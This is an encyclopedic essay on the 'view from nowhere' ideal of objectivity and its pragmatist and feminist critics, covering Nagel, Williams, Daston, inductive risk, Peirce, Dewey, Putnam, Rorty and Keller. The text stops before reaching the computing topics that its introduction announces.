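# The view from nowhere and its feminist and pragmatist critics, in science and computing

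## The ideal of knowledge without a point of view

The "view from nowhere" is a conception of the world that depends on no particular perspective. The phrase comes from the title of a 1986 book by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, but the ideal is older. It holds that what people know about the world should not depend on who they are, where they stand or what senses they happen to have. Many people think this independence makes science objective and is a good reason to trust a measurement over an opinion. Pragmatists, philosophers who judge ideas by the difference they make in practice, began to criticize the ideal in the late nineteenth century, and feminist philosophers and historians of science joined them in the 1970s. These critics argued that nobody can have such knowledge and that people who claim it avoid responsibility for what they say, though many of them still wanted a workable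 notion of objectivity. Since the 1980s the dispute has extended to computing, where it concerns who designs systems, who labels their data, and whether a language model can be neutral.

### From a warm room to a world without viewpoints

*Scientific Objectivity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes qualities that vary with a person's perspective from those that stay the same when the perspective changes, which the entry calls objective. It uses an example like this one: a person coming in from the snow finds a room hot, and a person coming from a sauna finds the same room cold, but the thermometer reads 21°C for both.

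In *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures he gave before writing the book, Nagel (1979) described how people arrive at the idea of such qualities. They first notice that things in the world cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies, which are also physical things. Warm air acts on the skin, for example, and the person feels heat. They then consider that the same air has other effects, such as making mercury expand in a tube, which would happen even in an empty room. The property responsible can therefore exist when nobody perceives it, and it need not resemble the feeling of warmth. Finally, they try to describe that property without mentioning how it appears to humans or any other kind of perceiver. Physicists did this with heat when they explained temperature by the motion of molecules. Such a description leaves out colour, taste, smell and felt warmth, and keeps only structure that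 mathematics can express.

Our senses still supply the evidence, but Nagel thought a creature with quite different senses could reach the same physics if it could reason and handle numbers. A person can step back from any view, form a new conception that includes the old view and its relation to the world, and then step back from that, with no natural stopping place. So objectivity comes in degrees. One view is more objective than another if it relies less on the individual's makeup and position, or on the kind of creature the individual is. Axtell (2016), in *Objectivity and 'First Philosophies'*, treats this definition, from the 1986 book, as Nagel's general view.

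The English philosopher Bernard Williams had already called this idea the "absolute conception" in a 1978 book on Descartes, and Nagel credited him with it. It is a description of the world as it is anyway, whoever is looking. Williams returned to it in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) to ask how agreement in science differs from agreement in ethics. People might come to agree in both, but in science the best explanation could be that they have found out how things are. Williams saw no coherent hope of such an explanation in ethics, at least at a high level of generality, even if everybody ended up with the same outlook.

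This argument needs a usable notion of "how things are", and two obvious ones fail. If "the world" means the stars, grass and tables we already believe in, then saying that the world shapes our beliefs only repeats those beliefs. If it means something prior to every description, nobody can say anything about it. Williams instead picked out, from among our beliefs, those that represent the world in the way least dependent on our own perspective. We know that grass is green, but that belief does not qualify, because only creatures with something like our eyesight would have the concept of green. A statement about the wavelengths that grass reflects is a better candidate.

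Williams gives the absolute conception its content by requiring that people who held it could use it to explain how creatures like themselves arrived at it, and why the world looks as it does from the various perspectives inside it. In the warm room, the motion of molecules and the physiology of skin should together explain why one person feels hot and the other cold. A theory that merely declared both feelings to be illusions would not meet the requirement. A much longer explanation, drawing on evolutionary biology and neuroscience, should account for how animals that feel heat and cold came to do physics.

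Williams qualified this ideal. He doubted that anyone could describe beliefs and theories, which are psychological and social, entirely without a human perspective, so alien investigators who shared our physics might not be able to follow our account of how we came by it. Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, recalled that he had thought it "extremely doubtful" that we could know we had attained the absolute conception, even if we had. He added, in reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that he had never imagined a description without concepts and had claimed only that some concepts depend less than others on our peculiarities. He also did not think the absolute conception would be the best description for every purpose, because people who want to make sense of their own activities need concepts that grew out of their own culture and history.

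### What the ideal is good for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four reasons to want knowledge without a point of view: it would help people settle disputes, explain things, predict them and control them. Such knowledge would be enough for each of these purposes if we had it, but it isn't necessary for any of them.

If the room has a temperature apart from how it feels, the facts can settle the two visitors' disagreement. A household could also settle it with a rule that the eldest is always right, but this would be a poor settlement because no one would learn anything about the room. The visitors would learn something from a thermometer, though it falls well short of a view from nowhere, for reasons discussed below.

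The ideal is more attractive when the aim is explanation. A botanist whose theory of trees used "height as seen by an observer" would get a different height from every position, and the theory would probably fail. A single height that belongs to the tree, together with some optics, explains both the tree and why it looks small from a distance. Still, people explain a great deal with theories that don't describe any ultimate structure. A doctor who attributes a fever to an infection, for example, makes no claim about what the world is like apart from all perspectives.

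Prediction and control need the ideal least. Engineers can predict the path of a spacecraft with Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's theory has replaced it as the better account of gravity, and ships' surgeons could treat scurvy with lemons long before anyone had isolated vitamin C. The practical case for the ideal is therefore weaker than it first looks, since a person who gives it up can go on measuring, explaining and building. But that person loses one explanation of why these activities work, which is that the successful theories are right about what is there. Philosophers call this position scientific realism, and the absolute conception underlies it.

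### The limits that Nagel set

Nagel himself did not believe that the objective view could include everything. People form a physical description of the world by setting aside how things appear to them, so it leaves out those appearances, even though they exist too. Nagel thought that philosophers too impressed by the success of physics had tried to force minds into the same kind of description, and had produced some very implausible theories.

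Nagel proposed a wider kind of objectivity for minds. A person can think of her own point of view as one among many, without turning any of them into a physical object, much as one can think of space without giving any point in it a special position. An investigator who observed animals that have a sense humans lack might work out how the experiences of that sense are organised, but would still not know what it is like to have them. In Nagel's example, even the most complete objective account of a cockroach's sense of taste would not convey how scrambled eggs taste to it.

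Nagel found it absurd to call the taste unreal, so he concluded that some of what is real lies outside every objective description. "Reality is not just objective reality," he wrote, and he argued that an objective conception is false unless it includes an acknowledgment of its own incompleteness. Similarly, he thought that some values in ethics could not be understood from a neutral standpoint.

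The self poses a further difficulty, because a description of the world from no point of view would include every person but seems to leave out the fact that one of them is me. In 1979 Thomas Nagel thought he could account for that fact by supposing that each person contains an "objective self", which forms the impersonal picture and then finds its own place in it. His 1986 book is less settled. Axtell quotes a passage in which Nagel writes that the personal and impersonal views produce "a split in the self which will not go away". Axtell also points out that Nagel combined realism with radical scepticism. If the world is as it is regardless of what anyone thinks, even the most detached view anyone reaches may be mistaken.

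Thomas Nagel wanted to keep pursuing objectivity despite its limits, because he saw no other way to learn about what lies beyond appearances. Mathematicians, he observed, keep using axioms even though no set of axioms can be complete. He treated the view from nowhere as a direction to move in. The feminist theorist Donna Haraway later called the claim to see everything from no position the "god trick". Her criticism applies better to people who think they have reached such a view than to Nagel.

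### How the ideal entered science

In *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, the historian Daston (1992) argued that the meaning of objectivity has changed over time, though philosophers tend to write as if it had not. She argued that the modern word combines several ideas with separate origins, and she distinguished three of them.

| Sense of objectivity | What it is about | What its followers try to keep out |
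|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The ultimate structure of reality | Consciousness as such |
| Mechanical | Recording by fixed procedure, without judgement | The urge to interpret, select or beautify |
| Aperspectival | Results that do not depend on who produced them | The quirks of individuals, and sometimes of groups |

Nagel's phrase fits most obviously in the last row. He and Williams also had the first row in mind, since they hoped that people could get closer to how things are by stepping back from their own perspectives.

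Daston found the beginnings of the aperspectival ideal outside science, in eighteenth-century rules for judging plays and conduct. The philosopher David Hume, writing about taste, advised the critic to forget any friendship or quarrel with an author and to judge as "a man in general". Adam Smith, in 1759, wanted people with conflicting interests to look at the matter as a third person with no tie to either would. Hume's critic, however, had to be able to take up many points of view, which is different from having none.

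Natural scientists of the time saw little value in the idea, because they weighed an observation by the skill and standing of the observer. When members of the Paris Academy of Sciences failed to reproduce the glowing barometers that the mathematician Johann Bernoulli had reported, the Academy's secretary blamed the strangeness of nature rather than doubt such an eminent witness. The Academy was also unpersuaded by many accurate reports from illiterate peasants who had seen meteorites fall.

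This changed in the middle of the nineteenth century, when scientific work came to depend on international journals, commissions and well-staffed laboratories. Results now passed between strangers with different training. They could use an observation only if it did not matter who had made it, and scientists began to value observers who were interchangeable. Astronomers, for example, had to press a button at the instant a star crossed a wire, but impatient observers pressed early and cautious ones pressed late. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, describe how astronomers worked out each observer's habitual error, the "personal equation", and corrected the times to those of a standard observer.

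According to Daston, scientists sacrificed skill for this ideal. A physician with long practice could feel fine differences in a pulse but could not put them into words, and the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey wanted recording instruments to do the job instead. Observers also stopped reporting that they had a head cold or that the telescope was wobbly, although such details had once helped readers judge an observation. In the extreme case, scientists gave up deeper or more accurate knowledge for knowledge they could pass on.

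Daston left open why the observations that are easiest to share should count as the closest to reality. Williams's argument about convergence offers an answer. If very different investigators arrive at the same description, the best explanation may be that it describes the way things are. This holds only if the investigators did not secure their agreement beforehand by leaving out whatever they could not agree on. Daston gives evidence that nineteenth-century scientists did this to some extent, dropping phenomena that were too variable or unpredictable for others to reproduce.

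Mechanical objectivity arose in the same period from a different worry. Daston and her fellow historian Peter Galison traced it through scientific atlases, the large illustrated volumes from which anatomists, botanists and others learned what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers were proud of their judgement in choosing or composing a typical specimen. Their successors came to fear that such judgement let pet theories and a taste for beauty influence the picture, and they turned to photographs, tracings and other procedures that left the artist less to decide. Francis Galton tried to obtain a general type without anybody's judgement by exposing one photographic plate to the portraits of several criminals in turn. This ideal can conflict with the others. A photograph of one misshapen orchid meets the mechanical standard, but a botanist may learn less about the species from it than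 from a drawing that an expert composed from several flowers.

### Numbers and distrust

Some of the pressure for impersonal methods came from outside science. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), which restates the historian's book *Trust in Numbers*, argues that people bind themselves to strict numerical rules when others do not trust their judgement. American accountants are one of Porter's examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that a company's figures can mislead without an expert to interpret them. Government regulators wanted standard categories that anyone could check, and the accountants largely lost.

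Porter's fullest example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs before Congress could authorise it. The congressmen who oversaw the work wanted projects for their own districts and asked few hard questions. Electricity companies and railways objected to public competition, and sent representatives to the hearings to challenge the Corps's sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. A more serious dispute arose when the Corps and another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and their different methods of counting benefits gave contradictory results. The political fight lasted more than a decade, and by the end a uniform method looked like the only way to avoid another.

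Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance", a way for people who do not know or trust one another to reach agreement. Heavy reliance on rules is therefore often a sign of a weak profession, since a strong one can insist on using its own judgment. His examples come mostly from accounting, public works and the social sciences, and he grants that in much of science people get by on shared skill and trust. He also sets aside the sense in which "objective" means true, so he explains the demand for impersonal numbers but leaves open whether those numbers are accurate. For example, two agencies may calculate a dam's benefits in the same way and both overlook the people who live in the valley.

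### Values, theories and evidence

The value-free ideal is weaker than the view from nowhere and has had more defenders among philosophers of science. It is the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. A chemist who relies on human senses and concepts can still try to meet it by keeping politics and self-interest out of that judgment. Its defenders allow moral and political values to influence the choice of research problem and the use of the results. They also allow "cognitive" values, such as accuracy and simplicity, which they take to be signs that a theory is true. The usual cautionary example is the Soviet biologist Nikolai Vavilov, whom the authorities sentenced to death because his theories of heredity did not match official ideology. He died in prison, and the state's preferred doctrine badly damaged Soviet biology.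 This is a strong argument against letting doctrine overrule evidence, but whether scientists can weigh evidence without any moral or political values is a separate and harder question.

Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when what people see, or what their words for it mean, depends on theories they already hold. At dusk, Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Earth stands still, would see the sun sink below the horizon, while Johannes Kepler, who believed that the Earth turns, would see the horizon rise to cover a stationary sun. In 1962, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn concluded from such cases that scientists cannot use observation as a neutral test between rival theories. The sunset alone hardly proves this, because both astronomers could record the same time for the sun's disappearance.

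A wall thermometer measures the length of a column of fluid, and whoever marks its scale has to assume something about how that length varies with temperature. Checking the assumption would require a thermometer that one already trusted. Mercury, air and water thermometers that agree at 0°C and 100°C disagree in between, so the fluids cannot all expand evenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how early experimenters got around this circularity. They looked for the type of thermometer whose individual instruments agreed best with one another, and air thermometers did best. They still had to assume that a thing has only one temperature at a time. The two visitors can agree on 21°C because the reading does not depend on either of them, but it does depend on earlier choices about fluids and scales, and on some theory.

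Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits more than one theory. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That total rules out six oranges, but we cannot tell from it whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

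The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why physicists cannot always settle a question just by looking. To test Newton's laws against the movements of the planets, an astronomer must also assume how many planets there are, what they weigh, how far the atmosphere bends light and how the telescope affects the result. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be wrong, and logic cannot show which. Duhem thought that physicists had to rely on "good sense" to decide. Several later philosophers described the choice of a theory as a kind of value judgement. If they are right, the scientific picture of the world depends partly on the people who made it, as well as on the facts.

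Other philosophers think the gap has been much exaggerated. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that its advocates confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. An astronomer can always rescue a theory by blaming the telescope, but may have no good grounds to do so. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, attributes the whole thesis to an impoverished account of induction. Laudan's objection defeats the idea that evidence leaves scientists free to believe whatever they like. It is much weaker against Duhem, from whom Laudan borrows it. Duhem also held that some opinions are unreasonable without being contradictory, and he thought it took a physicist's judgement to tell which.

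## Pragmatist objections, 1878 to 1990

Duhem relied on the physicist's judgement to settle what the evidence could not. Almost thirty years earlier, Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who measured gravity for the US Coast Survey, had relied on a community of investigators instead. Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, began by defining a thing as real if its characteristics do not depend on what anybody thinks they are, a definition Nagel could have accepted. If a woman dreams of a blue horse, the dream is real, because she had it whatever anyone later believes, but the horse is not, because it is blue only in her dream.

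### Peirce's community of investigators

Peirce thought that such a definition told people little about how to use the idea. His rule, which founded pragmatism, was to clarify an idea by asking what practical effects we expect its object to have. Real things affect an inquirer by causing beliefs, so Peirce asked how true beliefs differ from false ones, and looked for the answer in how scientists work. One scientist measures the speed of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and a third with laboratory apparatus. Their results differ at first but move closer together as each scientist's method improves. Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as what that opinion represents.

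This seems to make reality depend on opinion, but Peirce replied that it does not depend on what you, I or any finite number of people think. Stubborn people could delay agreement indefinitely. The whole human race might even believe something arbitrary until it died out, and the belief would still be false, because a later species able and willing to investigate would eventually reach a different one. Peirce therefore kept the independence from individuals that people had wanted from an observer outside the world, but did without the observer. He even wrote that no change in an investigator's point of view could prevent inquiry from reaching the final opinion.

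Williams also connected truth in science with convergence, but he thought that the way things are might explain why investigators agree. Peirce made agreement in the long run part of what "true" means. That makes it hard to account for facts that have left no trace, such as the contents of a lost book. Peirce answered that nobody can know in advance which questions are hopeless, since people had only recently learned what the stars are made of. That is a good reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't show that evidence of every past event survives, and Peirce himself called the expectation of convergence a hope.

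Peirce's definition also raises the question of what makes investigators converge. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. They could not tell whether a detector worked without knowing what result it should give, and they could not know that without a working detector. Collins argued that careers and social interests helped break this circle. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that experimenters had good reasons for their conclusions, such as calibration and the elimination of known errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such reasons still do not guarantee that a result reflects the facts alone. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments, and Peirce's argument depends on later work like this. But his definition gives investigators no way to tell whether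 their current agreement will last.

### Dewey against the spectator

John Dewey, a pragmatist of the next generation, attacked what he called the "spectator theory of knowledge" in *The Quest for Certainty*, a series of lectures he gave in Edinburgh in April and May 1929. According to this theory, knowing is much like seeing, in that the object affects the viewer but the viewer does nothing to the object. Dewey traced the theory to Greek philosophers who ranked the contemplation of unchanging things above practical work, which can always fail. He believed that later schools, though they disagreed about almost everything else, all assumed that inquiry leaves its object unchanged.

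Dewey started instead from situations in which something has gone wrong or become uncertain. A doctor with a feverish patient takes a blood sample, forms a conjecture and tries a treatment. The doctor has to act on the patient to find out what is wrong, and the inquiry succeeds when its conclusion settles the problem that prompted it. In *The Naturalization of Intelligence*, the eighth chapter of the published lectures, Dewey described the knower as "a participator inside the natural and social scene".

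This gives physics a different standing from the one it has in the absolute conception. Dewey thought physicists achieve such precision because they isolate a few conditions at a time. He saw their results as instruments for understanding the more complicated situations in which people live, and thought a competent physician or craftsman could claim scientific knowledge too. In one of his examples, applied physics has made a factory worker an attachment to a machine for several hours a day. Science has changed the worker's life without a matching increase in anyone's understanding of that life. If knowing is a kind of action, we can hold the people who apply physics in the factory responsible for this result, as we would for the results of their other actions.

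Dewey also appealed to Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which was then two years old. To observe an electron, a physicist must bounce at least one particle of light off it, and the collision disturbs the electron. Dewey concluded that the act of observing helps to produce what the observer knows. The principle gives him less support than he thought. Physicists now understand the uncertainty as a feature of the particle's quantum state that would exist even if measurement disturbed nothing. It is also the same for every observer, so it could belong to an absolute conception. And Williams never asked for a knower outside the world, since he required people who held the absolute conception to be able to explain themselves as part of the world.

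The past is a harder case for Dewey. A geologist who works out when a volcano erupted has solved a present problem, but the eruption was not a consequence of the inquiry. Dewey accepted that inquirers must take account of what exists, as the designer of a fountain pen or a locomotive must, and denied only that this means copying it. So he need not say that geologists cause eruptions, but he must admit that the geologist could be wrong about something she did not make, and many defenders of objectivity want little more than that admission.

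### The cost of being wrong

If inquiry is a kind of action, its mistakes have consequences, and inquirers have to decide which mistakes they would rather risk. The pragmatist William James observed in 1896 that "believe truth" and "shun error" are separate rules, since a person who believes nothing will never be wrong but will miss every truth.

The philosopher C. West Churchman (1948) connected this tradition with modern statistics in *Statistics, Pragmatics, Induction*, which drew on Peirce and Dewey as well as on the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Neyman and Pearson's tests require a researcher to choose how often to risk rejecting a true hypothesis. Churchman argued that nobody can make this choice well without considering what people will do with the result.

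Rudner (1953) gave the argument its best-known form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked the question in that form.

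Rudner knew that defenders of the value-free ideal already allowed values in the choice of problems and treated personal bias as a fault to reduce. Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had separated the discovery of a theory from its justification partly to keep science above the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s. Rudner argued that justification itself involves a value judgement, but he limited the role of values there to determining how much evidence is enough. Values do not count as evidence themselves, so a manufacturer's wish for a drug to be safe is no reason to think it is.

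Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Simple decision theory shows how the losses from the two mistakes set the standard of evidence. Suppose an inspector has to decide whether to withdraw a batch of a drug that has probability p of being harmful. Withdrawing a harmless batch is a false alarm, with a loss of C_false. Leaving a harmful batch on sale is a miss, with a loss of C_miss. Correct decisions carry no loss.

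| Decision | Cost if the batch is harmful | Cost if it is harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw it | 0 | C_false | (1 − p) × C_false |
| Leave it on sale | C_miss | 0 | p × C_miss |

The inspector should withdraw the batch when doing so has the lower expected cost:

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), so the inspector should act when

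p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the inspector should withdraw the batch when the chance of harm is greater than 10%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. An inspector who claims to leave values out, and acts whenever harm is more likely than not, has in effect judged the two mistakes equally bad.

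Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor may want the vaccine for children and a vet may want it for pet monkeys. Suppose the chance of live virus is 0.01. If the doctor thinks using a contaminated batch is 999 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the doctor should reject any batch with a chance above 0.001, including this one. If the vet thinks it is only 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 and the vet should use the batch. A scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis on behalf of both would serve one of them badly. The problem is worse for a law of physics, since people rely on it in countless decisions where errors have different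 consequences. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report only the probability and let other people judge how bad each error would be.

Jeffrey's proposal would save much of the value-free ideal, but he admitted that it had great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and many statisticians of the time thought that numerical probabilities often could not be justified. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, because textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed that when the starting probabilities are unknown, researchers should choose the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as a malicious opponent. In any case, researchers cannot calculate the losses without making value judgements.

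Rudner had expected someone to suggest that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of p has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He was right that people can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a statement about how confident they are. But a scientific adviser has to put something in the report. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics had found faults in Rudner's argument, and repairs it by considering the form in which advisers must communicate and the difference between private and public decisions. For example, advisers may have to choose between "likely" and "very likely" when their own confidence is vague and close to the boundary.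 Either phrase may mislead, so it is reasonable for them to consider which error would do more damage.

Similar choices arise before there is any probability to report. A pathologist who examines slides of rat liver in a test of a chemical must decide whether each doubtful patch is a tumour. Counting the doubtful patches raises the risk of reporting a false hazard, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real one. Researchers can publish their rule, or work out the result under both rules, but they cannot do this for every small decision in a study. Jeffrey's advice still leaves scientists with fewer value judgements to make, and it is worth following where it applies because a reader can do more with "a 3% chance of harm" than with "safe".

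Rudner wanted to revise the ideal of objectivity. He thought that scientists who ignored their value judgements would still make them, but haphazardly. He asked scientists to be precise about the value judgements they were making and the alternatives. He also hoped for a science of ethics that would establish which judgements they ought to make, but expected it to take generations.

### Putnam and Rorty

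In the 1980s Hilary Putnam and Richard Rorty, two American philosophers who drew on the earlier pragmatists, examined the idea of a single true description of the world. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described a view he called metaphysical realism, which holds that the world consists of a fixed set of objects independent of our minds, and that exactly one complete description of them is true. He called this a "God's Eye" view, because only someone outside the world could compare the description with the objects.

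One of Putnam's arguments concerns how to count the objects in a world that contains only three particles. Most people would count three. Some logicians treat any combination of objects as a further object, so they would add the three pairs and the trio and count seven. Putnam saw no fact that could make one answer right and the other wrong. A realist may reply that the two parties divide the same world differently, as cooks might cut the same dough. Putnam answered that the realist must then say how many parts the dough has, which raises the question again. This is a good argument against a single correct list of objects. It is weaker against Williams's more modest claim about concepts, because investigators who counted differently could still translate each other's results.

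In another argument, Putnam showed how to reinterpret "cat" and "mat" so that they refer to cherries and trees while "a cat is on a mat" stays true or false exactly as before. Matching whole sentences to the facts therefore does not settle what the words refer to. Realists usually say that cats cause us to use the word "cat", and that this fixes its meaning. Putnam replied that "cause" could be reinterpreted in the same way. Many realists found this unfair, since in their view the causal connection itself fixes the meaning, whatever anyone says about it.

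In place of the God's Eye view, Putnam proposed that a statement is true if it would be rational to accept it under ideal conditions. This proposal, which he gave up in the 1990s, resembles Peirce's final opinion. Rorty rejected any ideal limit. In *Solidarity or Objectivity?* (1985), he distinguished people who find meaning in their contribution to a community from people who find it in their relation to a reality beyond every community. He recommended the first attitude, under which objectivity would mean seeking as much agreement as possible among as many people as possible. Rorty thought that when we say a well-supported belief might not be true, we mean only that somebody may come up with a better idea.

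Putnam and Rorty disagreed about whether a community can be wrong by more than its own standards. In *Realism with a Human Face* (1990), Putnam insisted that whether a claim is warranted does not depend on whether most of one's peers would say it is. If almost everyone in a town is satisfied that the well is safe to drink from, they may still have poor grounds for their belief, even if none of them would admit it. Rorty thought that a critic of the town could only be speaking for some other community, perhaps an imagined one, whose standards the critic preferred.

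Richard Bernstein, another pragmatist, rejected the choice between objectivity and solidarity. In *The Cartesian Anxiety and the View from Nowhere*, Axtell (2016) explains that Bernstein blamed this choice on a fear inherited from Descartes, that knowledge must have an unshakeable foundation or else collapse into chaos. Bernstein saw objectivity as something that people achieve through continuing conflict and must keep rethinking, and he refused to reduce truth to justification. The well gives some reason to agree with him. If the townspeople fall ill after drinking the water, their illness shows that they were wrong in a way that no neighbour could. Rorty could say that the illness only caused them to change their minds, and that the reasons they then gave were still addressed to one another. Even so, an account of inquiry that covers only what people say to one another doesn't explain why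 they test the water.

### The defence of absolute representations

In his 1978 book on Descartes, Williams made an argument that pragmatists need to answer. If two people describe the world differently, and both have knowledge of a reality that was there anyway, it must be possible to explain how their descriptions fit together and why they differ. That explanation is a wider description, which may in turn differ from somebody else's, so the same demand applies to it. Williams thought this reasoning leads to the idea of an absolute conception.

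The British philosopher A. W. Moore developed the argument in *Points of View* (1997). He counted as a point of view any position from which someone might represent the world, including a time, a culture or a set of sense organs. "It is snowing today" can be true on Monday and "it is not snowing today" true on Tuesday, but joining the two sentences as they stand produces a contradiction, so one must first say which day each is about. Moore argued that true representations can always be combined in principle, because they are all about the same reality, and that combining them requires representations from no point of view. He also distinguished how people produce a representation from its content. A surveyor bribed by one side in a boundary dispute may still record the correct length of the fence. Scientists' interests and place in society therefore do not by themselves show that what they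 say is true only from that place.

Moore's distinction is useful whether or not his main argument succeeds. The argument relies on the assumption that every true representation fits into a single account, which Putnam would deny. It also gives no test for recognising an absolute representation, so anyone who claims to have one needs other evidence.

In *The Last Word* (1997), Nagel defended reason by arguing that anyone who criticises it has to use it. The claim that everything is subjective, for example, must be either subjective or objective. If it is objective, it is false, and if it is subjective, it gives nobody else a reason to give up objective claims. This argument works against anyone who asserts relativism as a general truth, but Rorty, one of Nagel's targets, said that he was recommending a more useful way to talk, not offering a theory of truth. Nagel can then ask whether it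 is more useful, and Rorty would have to give reasons. But people can rely on reasons without supposing that they have a view from nowhere. Peirce and Dewey, for example, criticised the idea of a detached observer and still thought that some inquiries are better than others.

### What feminists took from pragmatism

Feminist philosophers noticed how much of their criticism the pragmatists had anticipated. Rooney (1993), in *Feminist-Pragmatist Revisionings of Reason, Knowledge, and Philosophy*, traced a line of thought from Peirce through James to Dewey and compared it with recent feminist work on knowledge. Charlene Haddock Seigfried made the fullest case for an alliance in her 1996 book *Pragmatism and Feminism*. According to Code's *Feminists and pragmatists*, a long discussion of that book, Seigfried was attracted to the pragmatists because they refused to separate facts from values or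 theory from practice, began from concrete experience, and rejected the idea of the knower as a spectator. Dewey described inquirers who want to solve problems that matter in their lives, whereas much English-speaking philosophy had described interchangeable knowers who seek knowledge for its own sake.

Seigfried also drew attention to the women who had worked with the famous pragmatists, whom histories of pragmatism had mostly left in the background. They included the educators Ella Flagg Young and Lucy Sprague Mitchell, and Jane Addams, who ran the Hull House settlement for immigrants and the poor in Chicago. Addams gave Dewey the idea that inquiry begins in a "perplexity".

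Rooney drew on pragmatist doubts about the line between facts and values to criticize the value-free ideal. *Reconciling Objectivity and Accountability in Science*, a recent essay in the pragmatist tradition, describes Rooney's objection that no clear line divides "cognitive" values such as simplicity from moral and political ones. Whether a theory seems simple depends partly on which features of the world people want to bring together, and their culture influences that. The essay also argues that standards of evidence get their authority from their success in solving human problems, so it is important to ask whose problems they were.

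In a 1990 lecture, *Feminism and Pragmatism*, Rorty advised feminists to stop claiming that they had uncovered a hidden truth about women, and to think of themselves as creating new words and roles. He argued that people may not be able to recognise an injustice, even one they suffer, until somebody invents a way to describe it. The history of the phrase "sexual harassment", which American women began to use in the mid-1970s, fits this account well. But the women who adopted the phrase also thought that the harassment had been going on for years and that employers who denied it were wrong. Rorty's account explains why they needed the phrase, but it makes their complaint about the past harder to state.

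Seigfried and Code found a more basic fault in the older pragmatists. Dewey wrote that "men", by which he meant people in general, naturally take whatever they value most at the time to be the real. Simone de Beauvoir was writing about men as distinct from women when she said that they describe the world from their own point of view and mistake it for absolute truth. In a passage that Code quotes, Seigfried calls Dewey's philosophy "a view from a privileged center". Dewey wrote about children's education as if they grew up mainly among men, and he did not seriously challenge the division between men's public work and women's private work, although his wife, his closest female collaborator, ended up doing private work. Code adds that Dewey's "experiencer" is still a person of no particular kind. Dewey had put the knower inside a situation, but he seldom asked whether that situation differed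 for a man and a woman in the same household.

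## Standpoint theory and situated knowledges, 1970s to 1988

Many feminist critics of the 1970s and 1980s concluded that the supposedly neutral knower of philosophy and science had a recognisable social position. He was typically an educated white man who relied on someone else to cook his meals. Harding and Hintikka (1983) summarised the reasoning in their introduction to *Discovering Reality*, a collection of feminist essays. They argued that knowledge must rest on experience, that experience varies with what people do, and that women and men have done systematically different things. Scholars who mistake men's experience for human experience will therefore misunderstand both sexes, and they cannot correct this just by adding facts about women to theories built around men.

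One contributor, the political scientist Judith Hicks Stiehm, found an example in *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls's influential work of political philosophy. Rawls discussed what one generation owes another. Stiehm thought he was picturing male heads of households, because he considered their sons but left out the previous generation, which included many widowed mothers. Readers who pictured the same household would not have noticed the omission.

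### Keller on detachment

Evelyn Fox Keller, a physicist by training, wanted to know why people think of science as masculine. In "Gender and Science", an essay in the same collection, she used psychoanalytic theory to look for the answer in early childhood. An infant does not at first distinguish itself from its mother. As it learns that she is a separate person, it also learns that there is a world its wishes do not control. Children of both sexes go through this, but because mothers usually provide most of the early care, they come to associate closeness with women and separateness with men. A boy has to separate from his mother twice, first to become a self and then to become a boy. If people around him also treat independence as essential to manhood, he may grow up needing to keep his distance from others.

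In the traditional picture of science, the knower and the thing known stay strictly apart. Keller suggested that this picture would especially comfort people, of either sex, who were anxious about their own separateness. She argued that such people would therefore be more drawn to becoming scientists, and that as scientists they would preserve the picture.

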